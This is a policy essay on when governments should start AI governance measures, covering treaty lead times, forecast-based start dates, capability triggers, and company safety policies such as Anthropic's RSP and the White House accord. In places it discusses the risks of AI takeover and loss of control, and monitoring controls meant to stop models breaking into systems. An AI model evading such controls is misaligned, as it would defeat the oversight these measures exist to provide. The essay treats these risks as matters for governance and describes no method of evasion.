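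Both problems apply to AI. A rule made too early can miss its target. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a 600-page book on global AI governance by Maas, mentions that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace were over-extended. Governments that act too late can lose control over who is able to build the technology. If methods keep tripling in efficiency each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. Governments can inspect a handful of companies that spend $1 billion, but not every organisation that can find $4 million. A model dangerous enough to regulate today will still be dangerous then, even though the leading developers will have moved on to better ones.

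The dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, in three kinds of case:

- The technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant.
- The risk was hard to calculate, but a few competent organisations ran the technology and could build in several layers of protection. Civil aviation and nuclear power are examples.
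- The danger came from research itself, which public funders could interrupt. Biologists stopped some early experiments with recombinant DNA while they assessed the risks.

The same article lists AI among technologies that are hard to manage because they are broad and poorly defined, so a single rule covers too much or too little. This is true of the uses of AI, which range from spam filters to weapons. Training the most advanced models is more like nuclear power, since few organisations can do it and they need large, visible facilities. Governments can therefore regulate training fairly early, when they still know little about how people will use the models. They are more likely to write good rules for particular uses later.

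*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He recommended making decisions that can be corrected quickly and cheaply, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that everyone depends on. For AI law, this suggests licences that expire, mandatory reviews, and technical limits that a regulator can change without a new statute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but lets the European Commission change that figure. If training methods triple in efficiency each year, developers could train an equally capable model five years later with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, far below the original limit.

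People can correct a mistake only if they survive it and can still act. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when harms spread quickly through a complex system, acting early on poor information may prevent them, while acting later on better information may no longer work. On this argument, legislators should not apply the usual preference for waiting to harms they could not reverse. This doesn't justify every early rule, because an intervention based on poor information can also be useless.

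### When work is worth most

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asks which kinds of work are worth more when done early. He discusses one reason to wait and four to start soon, each of which bears on a different task of government.

The reason to wait is that people see distant problems poorly. They may work on the wrong problem, solve it in the wrong way, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord considers it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. The same is true of writing the exact safety tests that general AI must pass, because officials can't yet see what they would be testing.

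Course setting means checking whether the present direction is wrong and, if it is, changing it. The earlier people do this, the less effort they waste. One basic choice for a legislature is whether to regulate AI by its uses or by its capabilities. The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted systems mainly by intended use, which suits a program that screens job applicants but not a general model that anyone can use for almost anything. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reports that Maas proposes focusing on capabilities. A committee that settles this question in 2027 can save years of redrafting.

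Self-improvement covers anything that makes people or organisations better at their work for a long time with little upkeep. For example, a regulator could acquire secure computers, learn how the leading companies operate and train its staff to test models. The skill of designing tests stays useful much longer than any particular test.

Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. A government can apply the same reasoning to a shortage of inspectors. If it has 20 qualified inspectors and their number doubles every three years because each trains newcomers, it will have 160 after nine years. If it starts three years later, it will have only 80 by the same date. Ord also warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. Similarly, an inspectorate that recruits faster than it can train people might approve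 systems it doesn't understand.

Serial depth is the number of stages that must be completed one after another. It also determines how much extra money can speed up control research. An arms-control treaty for AI has many stages. Engineers have to find a way to detect large training runs, inspectors have to test it, diplomats have to write it into a treaty, and parliaments have to ratify the treaty. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other considerations, because examples from business suggested that people need to start only a couple of years early. International agreements have taken much longer than that.

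Ord's advice depended on when he expected human-level AI. In 2014 the surveys he used suggested it was 25 to 35 years away, so he recommended a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by more of the specific research. That decade has ended, and AI governance now has hundreds of practitioners, so part of the growth has happened. When the question was reopened twelve years later on the forum that hosts the Global Priorities Project copy of the essay, one reader argued that talent was still short and that other work had repeatedly drawn resources away from growth.

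How soon general AI arrives affects which work should come first. With thirty years left, a group that doubles every three years can grow a thousandfold, so recruiting is far more valuable than drafting. With three years left, it can only double, and the specific work has to start at once. However, Ord always allowed for some early specific research, because it shows whether a risk is credible and gives the field academic standing. Governments also have reason to start some work early, since one that has never tried to inspect a data centre will not know what legal powers its inspectors need.

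### How long governance takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its first bans applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU then postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponements lengthened the time from proposal to application by about 25% and 16%, so legislators who plan from official dates should add a similar margin.

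The EU's experience also shows that an early start can help even when the first draft is wrong. The Commission's drafters had not foreseen the technology that mattered most, general-purpose models, and the draft had no separate rules for them. Legislators added those rules while working on the bill, and they took effect less than three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If a new bill had been proposed on the day of ChatGPT's release and had moved at the same pace as the Act, the rules would have taken effect in March 2027, so starting early saved about 19 months.

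Nuclear control took much longer. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, almost 24 years after Baruch presented his plan. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The treaty was much weaker than Baruch's plan, since it let those four countries and the United States keep their weapons.

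Institutions with narrower tasks were set up sooner. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in July 1957, so it could take on the inspections that the treaty required 13 years later.

The United States and China first agreed to hold government talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Governments can arrange talks quickly because they bind nobody and need no ratification. But talks do not provide inspectors or limits on training, so the time needed to arrange them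 does not show how long a treaty would take.

We have only an estimate of how long a treaty on general AI would take. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), written for the European Union, says that creating and ratifying a treaty and setting up a system to govern AGI may take "ten, twenty, or more years". Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a network of futurists, does not explain how he reached this figure, but it is not pessimistic compared with the nuclear case.

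| Measure | Proposed | In effect | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | November 2023 (first talks agreed) | September 2026 (announced) | 2.8 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 |
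| Treaty and governance system for AGI (Glenn's estimate) | 2023 | 2033–2043 or later | 10–20 or more |
| Nuclear control | June 1946 | March 1970 | 23.7 |

These lead times are probably too short as a guide, because the list includes only measures that governments adopted or still expect to adopt, and leaves out proposals that failed. Fear can speed governments up, though. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A similar shock may speed up a simple measure, but governments can't plan on one, and an inspectorate would still need trained staff.

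### Calculating the latest start

A legislator can find the latest safe date for starting a measure in four steps:

1. Choose the chance of being late that you are willing to accept. The example below uses 10%.
2. Take a forecast and find the year by which it gives general AI that chance of arriving.
3. Choose a cautious lead time. An average one will be too short about half the time.
4. Subtract the lead time from the year.

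An early forecast, in Ord's essay for Forethought, gives a 10% chance of AI that could take over the world if misaligned within three years, or by about 2029. The most distant forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for machines that can do every occupation, has a central date of 2116 but still gives a 10% chance by 2037.

| Measure | Lead time in years | Latest start if the date is 2029 | Latest start if the date is 2037 |
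|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and an incident channel | 3 | 2026 | 2034 |
| First bans under a new law | 4 | 2025 | 2033 |
| Full duties under a new law | 7 | 2022 | 2030 |
| AGI treaty, Glenn's shorter figure | 10 | 2019 | 2027 |
| AGI treaty, Glenn's longer figure | 20 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Control on the nuclear timetable | 24 | 2005 | 2013 |

Even on the most sceptical forecast, keeping the chance of being late to 10% means that a treaty that takes ten years has to start in 2027, and one that takes twenty is already a decade late. People who expect general AI in the twenty-second century can therefore still have reason to begin negotiations now, unless they accept a larger chance of being late. If they accept 50%, the planning date becomes 2116, and a twenty-year treaty can wait until 2096. Because the choice between 10% and 50% moves the start by 79 years, a legislator should state it openly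 rather than plan around a median date without noticing that this means accepting 50%.

The acceptable chance of the law coming too late depends on how bad the consequences would be. If general AI arriving before the law led to catastrophe one time in ten, a 10% chance of being late would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe. The World Economic Forum notes that the US Congress had NASA track large asteroids when the odds of a collision were about 1 in 5,000 per century. Holding AI to the same odds would mean accepting only a 0.2% chance of being late, which no new law could now achieve. This comparison, like others with asteroids, supports cheap monitoring better than costly limits.

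Even when the latest start date has passed, starting immediately still reduces the risk. Suppose a government starts work in 2027 on a law that takes seven years to come into force, in 2034. On Ord's forecast, which rises from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2038, the chance that his kind of AI arrives before the law does is roughly a third. If the government waits until 2032 to start, the chance is a little over half, so each year of delay adds about four percentage points. On the sceptical forecast, each year adds only half a point on average. Someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight should expect a year's delay to add about two and a half points, and weigh that against how much another year of study would improve the law.

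By Glenn's own figures, the governance he calls for will probably be late. Glenn (2026) says that national licensing systems and a UN agency must be in place before AGI is released on the Internet, and cites a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AGI could arrive within three to five years of 2025. Glenn had earlier estimated that a treaty would take ten to twenty years, a figure he does not repeat in this essay. Counting from January 2026, when the essay appeared, a treaty would be ready between 2036 and 2046, at least six years after the period Schmidt predicted. Glenn does break the task into parts: an observatory to track research, international certification, a framework convention, and a study of whether an agency is feasible. The observatory and the study could start without waiting for the convention, as the IAEA did.

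### What to begin now and what to defer

Some urgent measures would probably be bad ones, so the decision should not depend only on how late a measure can start. A measure suits an early start if its lead time is long, its content does not depend on how general AI will work, and it is easy to correct. It is better still if it would be useful even if Ng were right and general AI were centuries away.

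| Measure | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of AI incidents and hours of agent work | Begin now | Useful for present systems, and past data can't always be recovered |
| Training of government evaluators and inspectors | Begin now | Growth takes years |
| Legal power to inspect and halt large training runs | Begin now | Seven-year lead time, but few technical details |
| Methods for verifying a treaty, and talks between the main powers | Begin now | Longest lead time and many serial stages |
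| Control research with long serial steps | Begin now | More money later can't replace lost years |
| Detailed safety tests for general AI | Defer | Depend on how the system works |
| A duty to use one particular control method | Defer | Nobody knows which method will work |
| The final powers of a permanent world agency | Defer | Hard to reverse |
| Legal rights for general AI | Defer | Depend on what kind of system it is |

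Incident reporting is the easiest early measure to justify. It would help regulators understand both the break-ins of 2026 and any later dangers, which addresses Ng's worry that distant risks draw attention from present ones. The World Economic Forum likewise suggests that work on general AI can build on policies for narrow AI. Companies will object that reports reveal their secrets, but a regulator can keep the details confidential and publish only the totals.

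The power to halt a training run is more controversial. A government can enact it years in advance and may never need to use it. If it waits, it may have to pass the law during an emergency. Opponents can fairly reply that governments tend to find uses for the powers they have. An expiry date, a right of appeal to a court and a published reason for each order would reduce that danger but not remove it.

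Excessive caution also does harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone, compared with about 4,000 eventual deaths from cancer after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. If fear of nuclear power kept coal stations open, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Russell draws a different lesson from Chernobyl, that the failure of safety also deprived people of the technology's benefits. The world added nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before the accident. Both points favour early work on inspection over an early and permanent ban, because inspection makes accidents less likely without stopping development.

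A deferred measure still needs preparation. Detailed tests for general AI would be mostly guesswork today, but evaluators can practise on present models and record what their tests miss. Somebody also has to decide when to return to each deferred measure. If the rules will take seven years and the planning date is 2037, drafting has to begin by 2030, even if the form of general AI is still unclear.

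## Planning for both an early and a late arrival

A government can use a planning date to decide when to start each measure, but not how to divide its staff and money between preparing for general AI in three years and preparing for it in thirty. It can prepare for one date or spread its effort over several. It can also agree now to act when AI reaches a certain level of capability, whenever that happens.

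### Why one date is a poor basis for a plan

In "Broad Timelines", a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should stop asking whether general AI will come early or late. Well-informed people have disagreed about this for years, and anyone who commits to a narrow range of dates must assume nearly all the others are wrong.

Even forecasters known for early dates have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as Ord gives it, has its peak in 2028, but only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides the forecast into American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A government that planned only for the likeliest term would be wrong 65% of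 the time. (Kokotajlo made this forecast before he wrote in November that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027.)

A single date also misleads the public. Forecasters who name a year usually mean the median, but most people will complain that year if nothing has happened. Ord expects such complaints about *AI 2027*, which was meant as an illustration but which many news outlets reported as a prediction. An adviser could instead tell ministers that leading forecasters can't rule out general AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

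Ministers may take a wide range of forecast dates as permission to pick the one they like. Ord compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt.

### If general AI comes late

Plans for a late arrival have to work under different conditions. By 2035 China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls, and may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. People who warned of an early arrival may have lost their influence. Some projects make sense on only one of these timetables. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord says that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if general AI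 is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

Slow projects also lose less value than people tend to assume. Ord gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes about five years to have an impact keeps 80% of its expected value, though he once thought there was no time to write another. A five-year project therefore only has to be 25% better than an instant one to be worth choosing. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

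His main example of what patience can achieve is Giving What We Can, a society of people who pledge part of their income to charity. He founded it with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Its growth shows how large the benefit of patience can be, but most new organisations don't grow that much.

### The case for concentrating on an early arrival

One reader of "Broad Timelines" accepted its main point but replied that most people should still work on early arrival. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The reply had three main arguments:

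- Work for an early arrival can be better targeted, because less will have changed by then, and fewer people are doing it.
- An early arrival is more dangerous, so the same work can prevent more harm.
- Work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if general AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if it comes early.

The third argument is convincing for trained inspectors and ways of testing models, which remain useful for years. It is weaker for a deal with the present leaders of companies and governments, who may no longer be in charge by 2035. Another reader doubted that focusing on early dates does little harm, because AI companies use the claim that general AI is coming soon to justify building it first.

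Ord accepts that planning for an early arrival has special advantages, and he wants governments to do more of it. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be devoting too much effort to it. In the interview with Wiblin, he suggests that people specialise in different arrival dates, so that together they cover the whole range.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future will be 30–50% better on the 2035 timetable than on the 2027 one, mainly because rapid change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

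The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably do this, because they can start at once. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. The estimates of how good the future will be are little more than judgements, but this difference between people and money doesn't depend on them. A government could apply this distinction by having its few AI experts prepare for the next two or three years and putting most of its new money into institutions that need longer.

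The best division of a budget also depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. If four times the money buys twice the effect, and the chance of an early arrival is one in three, the best plan spends 20% of the budget on early arrival and 80% on late. If each unit of effect is instead worth twice as much when general AI comes early, the best split is half and half. These numbers are invented, but putting the whole budget on one date wastes money if the last part of it would achieve more on the other.

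### A slow law and a quick measure

The following example also uses invented numbers. A government can pass a law that takes effect in seven years, or adopt a measure that is a third as effective but takes effect in one year. An option helps only if it takes effect before general AI arrives. The chance that general AI arrives in the first year is 3%, and the chance that it arrives within seven years is p.

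1. The law's expected value is 1 − p.
2. The measure's expected value is 0.97 × 1/3, or 0.32.
3. The law is better if 1 − p is greater than 0.32, i.e. if p is below about 68%.

Few published forecasts are that early. Ord puts the chance at roughly one in three. Kokotajlo's forecast reaches 63% by the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033, which makes the two options almost equal.

If an early arrival is twice as dangerous as a late one, protection against it is worth twice as much, and the law is better only if p is below about 52%. If p is one in three, the measure is better only if early protection is worth more than four times as much as late protection. The reader who replied to Ord could reasonably believe that, but would need to argue for it.

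Governments can often do both. The table shows the expected value of each plan, where 100% means the law is certain to be in force in time. The last row assumes that work on the measure delays the law by a year and that general AI has a 4% chance of arriving in that year.

| Plan | Chance of arrival within seven years: one in three | Two in three |
|---|---|---|
| Measure only | 32% | 32% |
| Law only | 67% | 33% |
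| Both | 77% | 55% |
| Both, with the law a year late | 74% | 52% |

Doing both is better than either alone, even if the law is a year late. The main danger is that legislators adopt the quick measure, feel they have dealt with the problem, and never pass the law. If the measure lowers the chance that the law passes from 100% to 50%, the value of doing both falls from 77% to 55% in the first column, which is worse than the law alone.

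### Triggers instead of dates

A trigger is an observed capability or event that, by prior agreement, brings a rule or safeguard into force. Triggers are useful when the arrival date of general AI is uncertain, because the rule starts early if AI advances quickly and burdens companies little if AI stalls. The designers of a trigger have to choose what to measure, the threshold, the response and the body that decides whether AI has reached the threshold.

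Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-documented attempt. It paired levels of capability with safeguards. A model able to help people make biological weapons, for example, needed stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic deliberately left the higher levels vague until it knew more about the models they would cover. In the early versions, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

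The table compares this policy with OpenAI's and with two government schemes.

| Scheme | What is measured | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Speed of AI progress | Stronger security, monitoring and outside review | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Ability to attack well-defended computer systems | Tighter controls and restricted access | OpenAI |
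| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, incident reports and security | European Commission |
| White House accord | No threshold | Controls and audits by agreed dates | The companies |

Voluntary triggers have had some success. Anthropic (2026) reports that its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish such policies.

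### Tests that stop giving an answer

A good measure has to keep working as models approach the dangerous level. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the time the trials finish.

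METR's time horizons have the same weakness, because METR can't measure them reliably above 16 hours. A legislator who had set a statutory threshold of 40 hours would now have no reliable way to tell whether a model had passed it.

Training compute is much easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act therefore requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, especially as methods improve. It works best as a first filter for choosing which models need closer testing.

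When tests are inconclusive, who has the burden of proof matters more than where the threshold is set. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. Requiring proof of danger would delay them far too long, so the rule should require safeguards unless the developer can show that the chance is below 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken precautions without such proof. Anthropic says it has applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level.

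### Leaving enough notice for the response

The threshold has to be below the dangerous level by at least as much as AI will improve while people carry out the response. For example, suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), horizons double every four months, and the response takes a year. Horizons would double three times in that year, so the threshold should be an eighth of 167 hours, or about 21 hours. If a regulator tests models only every six months, a model could pass the threshold just after a test, so the regulator has to allow for 18 months. The threshold then falls to about 7 hours, which the best models have already passed.

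Legislators can't wait for a trigger of this kind before starting on a law that takes seven years. The time horizon would double 21 times in that period, so the threshold would have to be 0.3 seconds. They have to pass the law in advance and write the trigger into it, so that only the last step, such as ordering inspections, depends on the warning.

Anthropic's early policy included a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. If "scale" means effective compute, which recently grew 10.7-fold a year, the margin would last about nine months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict it. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), one round of tests also finished three days after the three-month limit. The company then extended the limit to six months to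 avoid rushed tests.

OpenAI's experience shows how short the notice can be. It first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI placed the model at that level on 1 September, seven months after it first treated a model as High. It began to release Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI could restrict access in that time because it controlled the model, but no legislature could have passed a law.

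A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough to find security flaws, but it is much too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported.

### Companies that judge themselves

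A company that judges whether its own model has passed a threshold has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In August METR disputed a similar judgement, made under a later version of the threshold. In November Anthropic declared that this later threshold had been met, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has activated part of its safety framework. If METR was right in August, Anthropic responded about three months late.

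The safety researcher Greenblatt, in *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, mostly agreed with a critic who called the policy toothless, pointing to its relatively subjective criteria. Anthropic has since allowed more outside scrutiny. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, but reviewers who can only criticise a decision can't put a safeguard in place.

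Goals that a company sets and marks itself have some value. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards almost three months early. But the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It would have found it much harder to announce a failure that stopped a profitable release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for safety, and whether the case is good enough. A public regulator could do this if it had access to unreleased models and employed people who could test them. A law could also presume that a model has passed the threshold whenever its developer refuses access.

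### Thresholds rewritten under competition

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the promise to pause. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models.

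The argument is sound but incomplete, and the race model described earlier gives a similar result. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the promise had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so in the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The latter view goes too far, since Anthropic delayed training a model in November without having promised to, but nobody can base plans on a pause that the company is free to decide against.

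The new policy does contain commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. These are easier to keep, but someone must check what competitors are doing. A law that binds every leading developer would remove both the disadvantage of holding back alone and the excuse for not holding back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Events in 2026 suggest that governments should not rely on willingness alone.

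Companies can also change a threshold without removing it. The February version set the threshold for AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Cotra estimates that this would take about a tenfold increase in researchers' output, so AI would reach this threshold much later than the one those readers had assumed. Anthropic said the change only clarified its meaning. That may well be true, but a threshold that allows two such different readings is not precise enough for a law.

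An earlier change is harder to defend. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. A regulator could prevent such changes by requiring companies to publish them several months before they take effect and by applying the old rule to any model already in training.

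### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The text is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and it asks each company for four things:

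- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the accord's four parts sets a capability at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

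The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Any law would take much longer, so the accord resembles the quick measure in the example above. If the companies meet the deadlines, useful controls will be in place within about four months of the signing, but the accord has no penalty for missing them.

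The accord may have some legal effect anyway. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, whether or not it signed. A court might therefore treat a missing audit as evidence of negligence, but only after the harm had occurred.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complains that the government's framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports the June order, is confidential. Some details of the tests have to stay secret so that developers don't train their models to pass them, but the thresholds and responses don't. If those are secret too, nobody outside the government can tell whether it ignored a warning.

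### Combining a trigger with a date

A trigger can fail because a test stops working, a company hides a result or a regulator hesitates. Legislators can guard against this by adding a fixed date. For example, a law passed in 2030 could bring its duties into force as soon as an outside evaluator finds that a model has passed the threshold or a developer can't show that its model is below it, and on 1 January 2033 at the latest. If AI has stalled by then, the legislature can vote to postpone the duties. If legislators can't agree, the duties still take effect, whereas a law that needed a new vote to begin would leave the country without safeguards.

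Regulators should also rehearse the response on current models. A regulator that has never ordered a company to stop a training run doesn't know how long it takes to find the right data centre, read the evidence and defend the order in court. If a rehearsal takes five months instead of the planned two, the threshold is almost one doubling too high, and the regulator can lower it while there is still time.
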